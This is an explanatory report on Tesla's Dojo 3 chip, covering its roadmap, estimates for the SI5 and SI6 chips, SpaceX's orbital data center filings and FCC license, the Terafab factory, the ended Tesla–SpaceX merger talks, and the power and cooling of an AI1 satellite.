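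Many Tesla owners may have learned of the talks from *Tesla Dojo 3 Chip Discussions Begin* (2026), an article by Basenor, a company that sells car accessories. Its listed source is an X post by Sawyer Merritt from the same afternoon, less than two hours after Tesla published its results, and it adds nothing firsthand to the transcript. Musk did not say which day the talks began, so 22 April is only the latest possible start date.

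In January Musk had written that Tesla would "restart work" on Dojo 3, and in mid-April that it was in the works. "Begun to discuss ideas" is the most modest of the three statements and probably the most accurate. A chip team first decides what the chip should do and how to divide it into parts, then designs and checks the circuits, lays them out on the silicon and sends the design to the factory. In late April SI5 had reached the end of that process, SI6 was somewhere in the middle and D3 was at the beginning. Musk therefore listed his requirements in March, before most of the engineering, and Tesla could still have changed any of them.

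Musk also told investors on the April call that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, becomes the limit for demanding *transformer* models, the type behind most language models. He was explaining why Tesla's older cars can't drive without supervision, but the same limit held back Dojo 1, and D3's HBM would ease it.

Musk's remarks on the third-quarter call are relevant to D3 only because he discussed a factory that might make it. He expected Tesla's research factory in Austin to start commissioning machinery in the first half of 2027 and thought real production was likely in late 2028, according to AlphaSense's *Tesla Inc Earnings* (2026). This appears to be the smaller factory that he introduced in March. If Tesla waits for it to make D3, the chip can't enter production before late 2028, though an outside manufacturer might be quicker.

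### What Tesla published as a company

Tesla's written reports to shareholders from this period are much more cautious than Musk's statements. The first-quarter report, published on the day of the April call, gave cheaper training as the only purpose of Dojo 3. Tesla repeated this on X in *Q1 2026 Shareholder Update* (2026), and Musk reposted it. He had presented D3 as a space chip a month earlier, but the description he reposted would suit a chip in a Texas data center.

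Tesla wrote in the report that it was "continuing" its chip development with Dojo 3, while Musk said on the call the same day that his engineers had begun to discuss ideas. Both can be true if "continuing" refers to Tesla's chip work in general, but a shareholder who read only the report might have thought Dojo 3 was further along than it was.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, covers only the Cortex clusters in its section on training, not Dojo 3. It describes the Austin factory as a source of chips "for our products". Companies normally leave out projects still in early discussion, so the omission doesn't show that Tesla had dropped Dojo 3. But shareholders could not learn from either report that Tesla was designing a chip for orbit. They could hear it from Musk, including in the video of the March event, which Summyt's *TERAFAB*, an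 automatic summary, credits to Tesla's own channel.

### Which product the name refers to

Musk first described Dojo 3 as a board of SI6 chips. On the July 2025 earnings call, according to Tom's Hardware, he imagined putting two of the same chip in a car or robot and perhaps 5 to 12 on a server board. That conflicts with what he said later. In January 2026 he gave SI6 and Dojo 3 different jobs, and in April he listed them as separate chips. SpaceX could still fly a board of SI6 chips, which he considers good enough for the first few gigawatts, but that board would not be Dojo 3.

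"AI7/Dojo3" is harder to interpret, because Musk doesn't use the slash consistently. In "AI5/AI6" it joins two different chips, but in "AI7/Dojo3" and "AI8/Dojo4" it could join two names for one chip, two chips of the same generation, or a chip and the computer built from it. Basenor chose the last reading and wrote that Dojo 3 would use AI7 chips. The January list fits one chip with two names better, since space is the only use it mentions for AI7. By March the reports mentioned only D3, and the November roadmap lists D3 separately from the SI series. Most likely Musk used AI7 as a provisional name for the chip that Tesla now calls D3. If AI7 is instead the successor to SI6 in robots, Tesla has to design two chips, although the January list seemed to describe only one.

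Basenor also described Dojo 3 as Tesla's "first fully in-house supercomputer", with no GPUs from other companies. Musk said nothing like this in his remark on the April call, and Dojo 1 already used Tesla's own processors for training. The description is compatible with D3 being a space chip, because it refers to the whole system, which could be either satellites or a building with only D3 processors.

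Cheaper training for Tesla and computing in orbit are the hardest of D3's purposes to reconcile. Tesla could also use D3 on the ground, but it would be paying for radiation tolerance it doesn't need, in a place where cooling is easy. It could also send training work to orbit. Musk's February remark about inference suggests this, and Tesla uses reinforcement learning for its driving software. In March he predicted that computing in space would cost less than on the ground within two or three years, SpaceNews reported. If he is right, a chip designed for orbit would also lower Tesla's training costs. Otherwise, Tesla will probably have to find those savings in SI5 or in a version of D3 made for Earth.

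## What the November 2026 slides show

The roadmap became public through Anton Shilov's article in Tom's Hardware on 6 November 2026. The article credits its picture to Tesla and quotes a post on X whose writer had noticed the new chip names "in this latest presentation". ServerNews covered the roadmap on 7 November and 凤凰网 on 8 November, but both retold Shilov's article, so his is the only original account of the slides.

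### Where the slides came from

Neither retelling gives the presenter, event or date, and no Tesla page with the slides has been found. Tesla may have shown them at a recruiting event or an industry conference, as it did with the first Dojo, but that is a guess.

凤凰网 is inconsistent about whether the slides are official. It reports that Tesla disclosed the roadmap, but its headline uses a verb that often refers to leaks, and it calls one slide "alleged" when correcting the manufacturing process given there for SI4. The slide lists a 5-nanometer process, whereas 凤凰网 puts the chip in Samsung's 7-nanometer class, as Electrek (2026) had done in April.

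Either a forger or a hurried Tesla employee could make this mistake. Much of the other content was already public, so it doesn't help to decide between them. Musk had claimed a 40-fold gain for SI5 in April. In July, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Samsung's version of SI5 had reached tape-out, months after TSMC's. On 28 October, *弃用AI改称SI* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, reported that Tesla's owner's manuals for the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck had adopted the new naming and now called the car's computer the "SI Computer".

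The slides are probably genuine, since Tom's Hardware credits them to Tesla and they match what Musk had said about the chips. But the details of D3's construction and the figures for SI6 seem to have first appeared in these slides, and no other source confirms them.

### What Tesla disclosed about D3

ServerNews describes D3 as using chiplets, 2.5D and 3D packaging and stacked HBM, but doesn't specify which dies Tesla would stack. A stack of HBM is already a 3D structure, so "3D" may refer only to the memory. Tesla could also stack processor dies, or put a die full of SRAM on top of a processor die, as AMD does in some of its processors. Stacking SRAM this way would let D3 keep some of the fast memory that Dojo 1 relied on, but would make D3 harder to cool.

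ServerNews also quotes Tesla, in Russian, on the three aims of the Dojo 3 system: the space it occupies, model training and scalability. The English on the slide was probably close to "optimized for space, training and scale", though neither retelling gives the original wording. The English word "space" can mean room or outer space, but Russian has a different word for each, so ServerNews had to choose and used the word for room.

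The word on the slide is ambiguous, but it much more likely refers to outer space than to compactness. The main evidence is that Musk said in January and again in March that Dojo 3 was meant for space. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article also describes Dojo 3 as "headed to space". Compactness is still a plausible reading, because it is a normal aim for a training computer and Tesla promised in 2021 that Dojo 1 would have one-fifth of the footprint of existing systems. 凤凰网 mentions no purpose for D3 beyond training.

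In its next sentence, ServerNews writes that D3 will "apparently" suit conditions in outer space, meaning that at least some versions would resist radiation. It attributes nothing about radiation to Tesla, so radiation hardening appears to be a reporter's inference. The inference is reasonable, because Musk had included radiation in his requirements for the chip in March. If Tesla plans several versions, one without the protection could train driving models on Earth.

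IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), a report on Tesla's annual meeting published on 6 December, says Musk named AI7 as a possible later chip for cars. This weakens the case that when Musk mentioned AI7 in January, he was only using an early name for D3. Tesla may have split one planned chip into two since January, or Musk may have meant all along that D3 would belong to the same generation as AI7.

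### What HBM adds and what it costs

Dojo 1 had HBM running at 800 GB a second on interface cards at the edge of the grid, according to Tesla's 2022 Hot Chips slides. D3 would put the HBM in the same package as the processor.

An earlier revision of Dojo had no such cards, and its D1 chips waited so long for data that they ran at only 4 percent of their capacity, according to xpu.pub. The cards solved the problem without a redesign of the D1, but xpu.pub thought that a second or third Dojo would presumably have been cleaner and could have been more conventional. D3 would be more conventional, as Tesla describes it.

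Tesla hasn't given D3's memory size, but an example shows how much the change could matter. Suppose that each D3 package has eight HBM stacks of 36 GB, a size already in use, for a total of 288 GB. To hold the 16 TB that a trillion-parameter model needs in training, Tesla would have to use:

- With D1 chips, counting only their SRAM: 16,000 GB ÷ 0.44 GB = about 36,000 chips
- With the assumed D3: 16,000 GB ÷ 288 GB = about 56 packages

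A real training run would need more than 56 processors, because it also has to store intermediate results. But Tesla could choose the number based on how fast it wants training to run, instead of adding processors just to make the model fit in memory. A compiler can also divide a model among dozens of large memories more easily than among tens of thousands of small ones.

In orbit, the processors could also exchange corrections over wires inside one satellite instead of over laser links. This would be possible if each package and its share of the supporting electronics drew no more than about 2.1 kilowatts, because 56 of them would then fit within the 120 kilowatts of one AI1 satellite. Whether D3 can meet that limit is unknown.

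Bandwidth would improve too. Dojo 1's cards could send at most 18 TB a second to the 150 chips in a tray, or 0.12 TB a second per chip. A current HBM stack supplies more than 1 TB a second, so the eight in this example would supply more than 8 TB a second.

Tesla would give up some speed and efficiency in return. Reading from HBM takes longer and uses more energy per bit than reading from SRAM, because the data has to travel from another die. The extra energy adds to the heat a satellite must shed. HBM also tolerates less heat than processor circuits, and radiation can disturb the small electric charges that store its bits.

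The move would also make D3 more dependent on the memory market. According to EconoTimes, Musk said in November that higher prices for memory and storage parts had doubled the cost of manufacturing SI4. HBM costs considerably more per gigabyte than the memory in SI4.

It is less clear whether D3 keeps Dojo 1's best feature, the fast connections between its chips. A Dojo 1 training tile could exchange 9 TB a second across each of its four edges, according to the Hot Chips slides. Packages with HBM can also have fast links, as Nvidia's do, but Tesla has given no link speed for D3.

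### What the slides leave out

ServerNews and 凤凰网 give no speed, memory size, manufacturing process or schedule for D3. They also don't specify an orbit, power draw, cooling method, satellite or launch date. Both repeat detailed figures for the inference chips, so they would probably have repeated any D3 figures in Shilov's article.

The most serious omission is D3's power draw, because the chip is supposed to work in orbit. 凤凰网 gives SI5's expected draw as 250 to 800 watts, depending on the use, so an AI1 satellite's 120 kilowatts could run between 150 and 480 SI5 chips if nothing else needed power. Without a figure for D3, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how many D3 chips a satellite could run or how much training they could do.

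### The figures for SI5 and SI6

The slides give much more detail about the inference chips. The table combines figures from the slides, Tom's Hardware's estimates as reported by 凤凰网, and Musk's production date for SI5.

| | SI4 | SI5 | SI6 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Baseline | 40 times SI4 | 80 times SI4 | Not given |
| Memory | Probably 16 GB | 6 times SI4, about 96 GB | 9 times SI4, about 144 GB | HBM, size not given |
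| Process | 5 nm on the slide, 7 nm in press reports | 3 nm at TSMC, 2 nm at Samsung | 2 nm at Samsung | Not given |
| Package | Conventional | Several dies in a module | Several dies in a module | Chiplets, 2.5D and 3D |
| Expected | In cars now | Volume production in April 2027 | 2029 to 2030 | Not given |

At one point 凤凰网 gives SI6 eight times the memory of SI4. This is probably a slip, because the 144 GB it lists for SI6 is nine times SI4's 16 GB.

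The sizes in gigabytes also depend on which version of SI4 Tesla used as its baseline. In April Musk said Tesla planned to double the chip's memory from 16 to 32 GB, Electrek reported. If Tesla used the 32 GB version, SI5 would have 192 GB and SI6 288 GB. But that version wasn't due to enter production until 2027, so the 16 GB version is the more natural baseline. The rise in memory prices also makes the larger sizes harder to believe for a chip that has to be cheap enough for a car.

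SI5's memory would be large but fairly slow. 凤凰网 estimates its bandwidth at 768 to 1,536 GB a second, depending on the type of graphics memory. When a language model writes text, the chip typically reads all the model's parameters once for each word or piece of a word. If the parameters filled SI5's 96 GB, the chip could read them only 8 to 16 times a second. Each read can serve many users at once, but the limit is still a reason Tesla would want HBM in D3, even though SI5 is also due to go into its training clusters.

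### How fast SI5 and SI6 would be

Tesla has not published SI4's speed, so a multiple of SI4 doesn't translate directly into operations per second. Tom's Hardware estimated the speed from the previous chip, HW3, which Tesla rates at 72 TOPS, or 72 trillion operations a second. Musk had described SI4 as three to eight times as powerful as HW3. The calculation for SI6 is therefore:

- SI4: 72 × 3 = 216 TOPS at the low end, and 72 × 8 = 576 TOPS at the high end
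- SI6: 216 × 80 = 17,280 TOPS at the low end, and 576 × 80 = 46,080 TOPS at the high end

IT之家 gives figures that narrow the range: about 500 TOPS and 32 GB of memory for SI4, and 144 TOPS for HW3. These must be totals for the car's computer, which holds two chips, because one HW3 chip reaches 72 TOPS and one SI4 chip has 16 GB. A single SI4 chip would then reach about 250 TOPS, near the bottom of the range, and 80 times that is 20,000 TOPS.

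The meaning of the multiples is less clear. According to 凤凰网, Musk explained SI5's 40-fold gain as eight times the computing power and a further fivefold gain from optimizing the silicon. Only the first factor adds operations per second, but 凤凰网 multiplies SI4's TOPS by the full 40, which gives 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for SI5.

Musk's statements about raw computing power consistently point to a much lower figure. TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) put the chip at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS in November 2025, five times SI4. A year later Musk spoke of about 10 times SI4's raw computing power. According to IT之家, he said at the annual meeting that SI5 had five times the computing power of two SI4 chips, which is also 10 times that of one. If one SI4 has 250 TOPS, 10 times that is 2,500 TOPS, and the older factor of eight gives 2,000. SI5's real speed is therefore probably 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, about a quarter of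 what the slide's multiple suggests.

The remaining factor of five may be real for some tasks, because a chip can gain that much if it has circuits for operations that its predecessor had to perform in many simpler steps. In April Tom's Hardware reported the 40-fold figure as a maximum "in certain scenarios", but both accounts of the slides omit that condition. Musk seems to have used the same factor of five in November when he projected up to 50 times SI4's overall performance, since 10 times five is 50.

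If Tesla measured SI6 in the same way, 80 times SI4 means twice SI5, or 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS. If the 80 refers only to raw operations, SI6 would reach about 20,000 TOPS. The lower figure is more plausible. SI6 would use the same class of process as Samsung's version of SI5, so performing eight times as many operations as SI5 would take far more silicon or less precise arithmetic.

### The comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

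Tom's Hardware compared its estimate for SI6 with Rubin, the Nvidia processor now shipping to customers. Rubin reaches 50 petaflops for inference and 35 for training with 4-bit numbers, and 17.5 with 8-bit or 6-bit numbers. The two chips look similar, since the SI6 estimate is 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS, or 17.28 to 46.08 thousand trillion operations a second.

The speeds of SI6 and Rubin are comparable only if both were measured with the same *number format* (how a chip represents each number), and Tesla hasn't disclosed SI6's. With fewer bits per number, a chip can fit in more arithmetic units and move more numbers at once, but each number is less precise. Rubin is nearly three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

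| Estimate for SI6 | Share of Rubin's speed if SI6's figure is 4-bit | Share if it is 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS | 8 to 10 percent | 23 to 29 percent |
| 17,280 TOPS | 35 percent | 99 percent |
| 46,080 TOPS | 92 percent | 263 percent |

HW3's 72 TOPS counted 8-bit operations, which suggests that the right-hand column applies, but Tesla could have changed the format between generations. HW3 also worked with whole numbers, while Nvidia's figures are for floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values and are more useful in training. So even a result near 100 percent would not mean that SI6 matches Rubin for training. Nvidia will also probably have replaced Rubin by the time SI6 arrives.

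### Factories and dates

The expected date for SI6 is also late by Musk's standard. According to TrendForce, he said in November 2025 that Tesla aimed to bring a new chip design into mass production every 12 months. If volume production of SI5 begins in April 2027 and SI6 follows in 2029 at the earliest, the gap will be at least 20 months.

Samsung is to make SI6, and 凤凰网 reports that Tesla does not expect to produce it at Terafab on Intel's 14A process in the 2030s. That leaves room at Terafab for D3. Musk said in March that chips of this kind would take most of the first factory's output, but the roadmap doesn't assign D3 to any factory. In April SI6 was already in design, while D3 was still at the early-ideas stage. D3 will probably not arrive before 2029 either, unless Tesla has moved it ahead since April.

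## How Dojo 3 fits SpaceX's plans and filings for orbital computing

Tesla did not name a satellite for D3 in its slides, but SpaceX has described its plans for orbital computing in filings with two US regulators. It applied for a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates satellites' use of radio, and registered its June 2026 share offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

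### The argument for orbit

SpaceX set out Musk's case at length in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus filed on 1 June. The argument starts from a shortage of electricity. US generation grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while AI companies' demand rose much faster. Each new gigawatt on the ground needs land, a grid connection and often a new power plant, and each project makes the next one harder. Satellites carry their own power supplies, so they don't become harder to power as more are launched.

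Sunlight is also stronger and steadier in orbit. SpaceX wrote that a solar panel there can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as one on Earth. That is about right. A panel above the atmosphere that always faces the sun receives roughly 1,360 watts per square meter, while one in a sunny place on the ground averages perhaps 250 because of nights, clouds and low sun.

The argument also depends on launch costs. With Starship, its reusable heavy rocket, SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from the historical average. If power on the ground keeps getting scarcer and launches keep getting cheaper, orbit will eventually become the better place to add computing, and SpaceX will benefit first because it has the rockets.

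The argument for orbital computing is stronger on speed than on price. SpaceX expects energy for its satellites to cost almost nothing in orbit, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. In 2024 Musk put the cost of a system of 10,000 H100s at $500 million, or $50,000 per processor. If each processor draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and runs for five years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $4,300, less than a tenth of the hardware cost. Saving that much would not pay for much of a satellite, but getting a gigawatt of computing running years earlier could be worth far more.

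The shortage has not yet stopped SpaceX from building on the ground. The company started the first part of Colossus II, a data center complex in Tennessee and Mississippi, in 91 days, and its two Colossus sites together provide about one gigawatt. This record complicates Musk's case, which is about the next tens or hundreds of gigawatts.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX expects to begin deploying its computing satellites "as early as 2028" and wrote that there could eventually be millions of them. It gave inference as its example of the work they would do. Inference suits its plan to redirect traffic to other satellites when hardware breaks, because each user's request is separate. When a processor fails during training, however, the others may have to stop and go back to the last saved copy of the model. D3 is a training chip, so in orbit it would have to do mostly inference or run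 the kinds of training that consist largely of inference, as Musk suggested in February.

According to the prospectus, launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year would mean carrying about a million metric tons to orbit annually. Musk expects to need Dojo 4 at that level. SpaceX launched about 7,400 tons from its founding to March 2026, so it would have to lift 135 times that amount every year. At 100 tons per Starship, this comes to 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day. The estimate also assumes that satellites can carry more than 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, so a 120-kilowatt satellite could weigh no more than 1.2 tons.

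SpaceX is counting on a base on the Moon to reach a terawatt a year, Musk's long-term goal for orbit. It intends to build a *mass driver* there, an electromagnetic track that would launch payloads into space without rockets. The largest figures for Terafab's output therefore depend on industry on the Moon as well as a chip factory in Texas.

In its risk factors, SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing plans are at an early stage, rely on "unproven technologies" and may never be commercially viable. US law requires such warnings, and companies word them broadly because they give some protection against lawsuits. But this warning is hard to reconcile with the summary of the same offering, in which SpaceX called itself the only company to have "already accomplished the key technical challenges". Its roughly 9,600 Starlink internet satellites support part of that claim, because they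 show that SpaceX can mass-produce satellites, steer them around each other and link them by laser, but they are not evidence that it can cool 120 kilowatts of AI processors in a vacuum.

SpaceX also had a reason to be optimistic about orbital data centers. Carlson and Grush reported in March that raising money for them was one of the main motives for the company's share offering, which became the largest ever.

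### The license for a million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026, twelve days after Musk announced the restart of Dojo 3. It asked to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Lasers would carry most of the data between these satellites and to the Starlink network, which would pass it to the ground. The satellites would use radio mainly for control and as a backup.

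Some of the satellites would use *sun-synchronous* orbits, which pass near the poles and can follow the line between day and night, so that the solar panels are almost always lit. Others would fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, where a satellite can spend up to 38 percent of each orbit in Earth's shadow at an altitude of 500 kilometers and up to 28 percent at 2,000. These satellites would need batteries or have to pause their work in shadow, so the argument that orbit provides constant sunlight applies to only part of the constellation.

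SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several of its usual rules. Normally the FCC considers competing applications for the same frequencies together, so that the first applicant can't shut out the rest. An operator must then launch half of its satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million. These rules discourage companies from holding licenses they don't intend to use. In *Waiver Requests* (2026), an attachment to its application, SpaceX argued that the rules served no purpose in this case because it would use radio only as a backup, would not interfere with other operators and would claim no protection from interference by them.

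That argument addresses radio frequencies but not room in orbit. A million satellites could get in the way of other operators even if they never transmitted. Amazon and Viasat, which compete with SpaceX in satellite internet, objected, as did the American Astronomical Society, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). SpaceX replied in its March *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it needed the satellites to meet surging demand for AI computing.

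The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reported deadlines for the first satellite, half the constellation and the full constellation. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* also reported a deadline for the first 10 percent. The table compares these deadlines with the usual rule and converts the number of satellites into computing power at 120 kilowatts each.

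| Satellites in orbit | Usual deadline | SpaceX's request | FCC's deadline | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | November 2033 | 120 kilowatts |
| 100,000 | None | None | 2035 | 12 gigawatts |
| 500,000 | November 2032 | None | November 2038 | 60 gigawatts |
| 1,000,000 | November 2035 | None | November 2040 | 120 gigawatts |

SpaceX still has deadlines, but it got five or six more years than the usual rule allows. According to Newsweek, the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites. When an operator misses a deadline, the FCC usually lets it keep the satellites it has launched and withdraws permission for the rest, so the penalty for SpaceX would probably be a smaller constellation.

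The license is small compared with Musk's targets. A million AI1-sized satellites would total 120 gigawatts, little more than one year's launches at the rate he wants to reach with Dojo 4. In March he said he expected later satellites to reach the megawatt range, Carlson and Grush reported. At a megawatt each, a million satellites could total a terawatt, the amount he wants to launch into orbit each year in the long term.

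The FCC may also have approved different altitudes from the ones SpaceX requested. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives a range of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, with an upper limit about half the original one. The lower maximum altitude would make Tesla's job easier, because Earth's inner radiation belt becomes much stronger above about 1,000 kilometers.

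The approval helps D3 most by giving SpaceX time. SpaceX could fly its first satellites in 2028 with other processors and still have most of the constellation left to launch if D3 arrived in 2029 or 2030. It also told the FCC that it would use different versions of the satellite hardware in different orbits. Neither the schedule nor the hardware plan commits SpaceX to Tesla's chip, and the FCC did not assess whether the computing would work. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from service, so outsiders will be able to check its progress without relying on Musk's forecasts.

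### Terafab and a customer for D3

Terafab is the factory project most likely to make D3 in large numbers, though Tesla hasn't assigned the chip to it. Tesla and SpaceX plan to run it jointly, but by June they had agreed only on what SpaceX called "a general framework". They would still have to negotiate timelines, milestones and capital spending for each project. The main commercial questions therefore remain open, including how much each company pays and which gets chips first in a shortage.

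In March, Electrek estimated that the project would cost $25 billion, while Evertiq has reported initial spending of $16.8 billion by the two companies on the Texas plant. Either amount would cover only a small fraction of the cost of a factory complex that could produce a terawatt of chips a year, which is far more than the whole industry makes today.

Intel joined in April 2026, and SpaceX expects it to contribute expertise in designing, manufacturing and packaging high-performance chips. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run an advanced chip factory, so they need a partner that has. Intel's packaging experience would be especially useful for D3, which combines several dies with stacked memory. SpaceX doesn't mention money from Intel in its description.

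Musk wants to send about 80 percent of Terafab's computing output to space, Electrek reported in March. If he does, the division of costs will matter to Tesla's shareholders. If Tesla and SpaceX split the initial $16.8 billion equally and Tesla received the remaining 20 percent of the output, Tesla would pay $8.4 billion, about $5 billion more than the $3.4 billion proportional to its share. The difference would be a subsidy to SpaceX unless Tesla recovered it in some other way, such as a profit on each D3 it designed.

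Whether Tesla would earn such a profit is unknown. It could sell finished D3 chips to SpaceX, as Nvidia sells its processors, or license the design for a fee while Terafab made the chips for SpaceX. The two companies could also share the costs and output of D3, in which case Tesla might earn nothing from the chips that went to orbit. Carlson and Grush name SpaceX and xAI as possible users of the space chip, but that does not establish that either would buy it. No purchase contract for D3 is publicly known, and there may not be one, since Tesla's engineers had only begun to discuss ideas for the chip in April.

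SpaceX may not need Tesla's design. It told investors that it plans to "design chips that are optimized for the space environment", which is D3's purpose on Tesla's roadmap. It also wrote about developing proprietary chips, building on the custom ones it designs for Starlink satellites. SpaceX may have meant its joint work with Tesla, since it made the first statement in a passage about Terafab. But SpaceX has its own chip designers, so it could take over the project or build a rival to it.

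### Nvidia's place on the satellites

SpaceX calls its computing constellation Starmind. *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 25 August 2026) reported that the constellation will use Nvidia GPUs. The likely candidate is Vera Rubin, the generation Nvidia is shipping now, which pairs the Rubin GPU with a general-purpose processor called Vera. D3 is still at an early stage, so Nvidia's chips will almost certainly reach orbit first.

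In February Musk said SI5 and SI6 were good enough for the first few gigawatts, but SpaceX has since chosen Nvidia processors for at least part of that capacity. The choice makes sense because SpaceX can buy those processors today, its AI engineers already use them, and a failure in orbit will be easier to diagnose if the same chip works on the ground.

The first satellites will need few processors by the industry's standards, and Nvidia could easily supply them. A hundred satellites would draw 12 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of the computing power SpaceX already has at its Colossus sites. At 10 gigawatts a year, the lower limit Musk set for Dojo 3, SpaceX would need about half of what Musk says all makers of advanced chips now produce, and it would compete with Nvidia's other customers for that supply. D3 and Terafab make the most sense at that scale. If Starmind stays small, SpaceX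 can keep buying from Nvidia and may never need its own chip.

D3 would also have to be a better choice than whatever Nvidia is selling by then. SpaceX told investors that its way of building satellites should let it fly "the latest AI processors", and it has no obvious reason to accept a slower one from Tesla. SpaceX could still choose D3 for a lower price, since the two companies would avoid Nvidia's profit margin. It could also choose D3 if the chip tolerated enough heat and radiation to make the satellite lighter. A moderately slower chip could then deliver more computing per ton launched, which may matter more to SpaceX than the chip's speed on the ground.

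Dojo 1 and Dojo 2 both lost out to Nvidia's processors. D3 faces the same competitor, with the added difficulty that another company will decide whether to use it.

### The end of the merger talks

A merger would have removed that difficulty by putting the chip designers and their customer in one company. Musk called it "a good idea" on 20 October, and special committees of the two boards negotiated over the terms.

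Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, who led its committee, told shareholders at the annual meeting on 3 December that merger talks with SpaceX were progressing but that the companies had no agreement and could not guarantee one. She also said that neither Tesla nor Musk would answer questions about the deal, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并谈判仍在推进，董事长称尚未达成协议* (2026). Musk did not mention the merger in his own remarks, according to 胡's *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜* (2026).

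The published accounts of the meeting do not mention Dojo 3 either. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) covers Musk's comments on SI5 and Terafab, and IT之家 covers those on AI7. Musk argued that Tesla needed the factory because today's suppliers could not make enough chips to scale up its Optimus robots. In March he had emphasized space, saying most of the computing power would go there.

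Four days later the companies ended the talks. Tesla disclosed that the committees could not agree on terms, including each company's value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*). Both companies dissolved their committees, and SpaceX said it would concentrate on its "stand-alone strategy and mission". Tesla and SpaceX will therefore have to agree on a price for D3, or some other way to share its costs, as two separate public companies.

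### Whether Tesla would be paying for SpaceX's needs

Critics worry that Tesla's shareholders will end up funding SpaceX. Tesla announced its investment in xAI weeks before SpaceX took over xAI. Tesla would now assign engineers to a chip for SpaceX's satellites and spend money on a factory that would mostly serve those satellites.

SpaceX needs money for its AI business, which lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The business also spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings that year and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

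Musk's holdings give him a reason to favor SpaceX. He owns about 45 percent of it but only about a fifth of Tesla. If a badly priced chip contract moved a dollar of value from Tesla to SpaceX, he would lose about 20 cents through his Tesla shares and gain about 45 cents through his SpaceX shares. He may not intend to do this, but Tesla's other shareholders have to rely on its board to prevent it.

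In *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, Lambert (2026) questioned whether Tesla's board is independent enough. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs Tesla's executive pay and governance committees, joined SpaceX's board in February. Lambert also pointed out that some of Musk's Tesla pay awards could be triggered by the price of a merger alone. That concern is less pressing now that the merger talks have ended, but Ehrenpreis would still have duties to both sides of any contract for D3.

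The companies answered concerns about the merger with procedural safeguards. They kept Musk off both committees, and a deal would have needed approval from holders of more than half of all Tesla shares. The outcome partly supports them, because the committees rejected a merger that Musk had publicly favored. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the analyst Dan Ives thought Tesla had to be valued above $475 a share and that SpaceX's board wouldn't go that high. If Ives is right, Tesla's committee held out for a better price.

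Some investors also thought a deal would benefit Tesla's shareholders. The research firm New Constructs called a deal with SpaceX "the only way to bail out Tesla shareholders" (Tiarsmith, 2026). Tesla's shares fell by more than 11 percent on the morning the talks ended, while SpaceX's rose by up to 3.5 percent before slipping. Evidently many investors had expected SpaceX to pay generously for Tesla.

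Tesla defends Terafab by saying it needs the factory for its own cars and robots. That is plausible for the inference chips, which Tesla will use in large numbers, but weaker for D3, because Tesla has announced no use of its own for a radiation-tolerant chip. The protections that applied to the merger also don't automatically apply to a chip supply contract. Such a contract normally needs no shareholder vote, and the committee that negotiated for Tesla without Musk no longer exists.

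## Calculating the power and cooling of a computing satellite

Tesla has not shown a satellite for D3, so the best test case is AI1, the satellite SpaceX designed for its Starmind constellation. SpaceX has published enough about AI1 for outsiders to calculate how large its solar panels must be and how hot its radiator would run. The radiator's temperature matters most for D3 because it determines how hot the chip has to run.

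### The AI1 design

AI1's computers would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The unfolded satellite would be 70 meters wide and 20 meters tall, according to SpaceX's constellation page, *Starmind*. It would fly at 600 kilometers and have up to 110 square meters of liquid radiators, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Pumps would circulate a coolant, probably ammonia, to carry heat from the processors to the radiator panels. The design includes spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids.

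Musk compared AI1's power to that of one Nvidia GB300 rack, which is rated at 140 kilowatts, so AI1 could run such a rack at full power only during peaks. TechSpot reported that AI1 can carry different chips, and that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the first satellites would use Nvidia hardware and later ones would use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab. The Terafab chips sound like D3, though the article doesn't name it.

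The "AI Sat Mini" that Musk showed in March was less powerful than AI1 but much longer. It would have given its processors 100 kilowatts and had a radiator of about 100 square meters. From a drawing that Musk said was to scale, SpaceNews estimated that it was more than 170 meters long. By June SpaceX had raised the power by 20 percent but the radiator area by only 10 percent, so AI1's radiator has to run slightly hotter.

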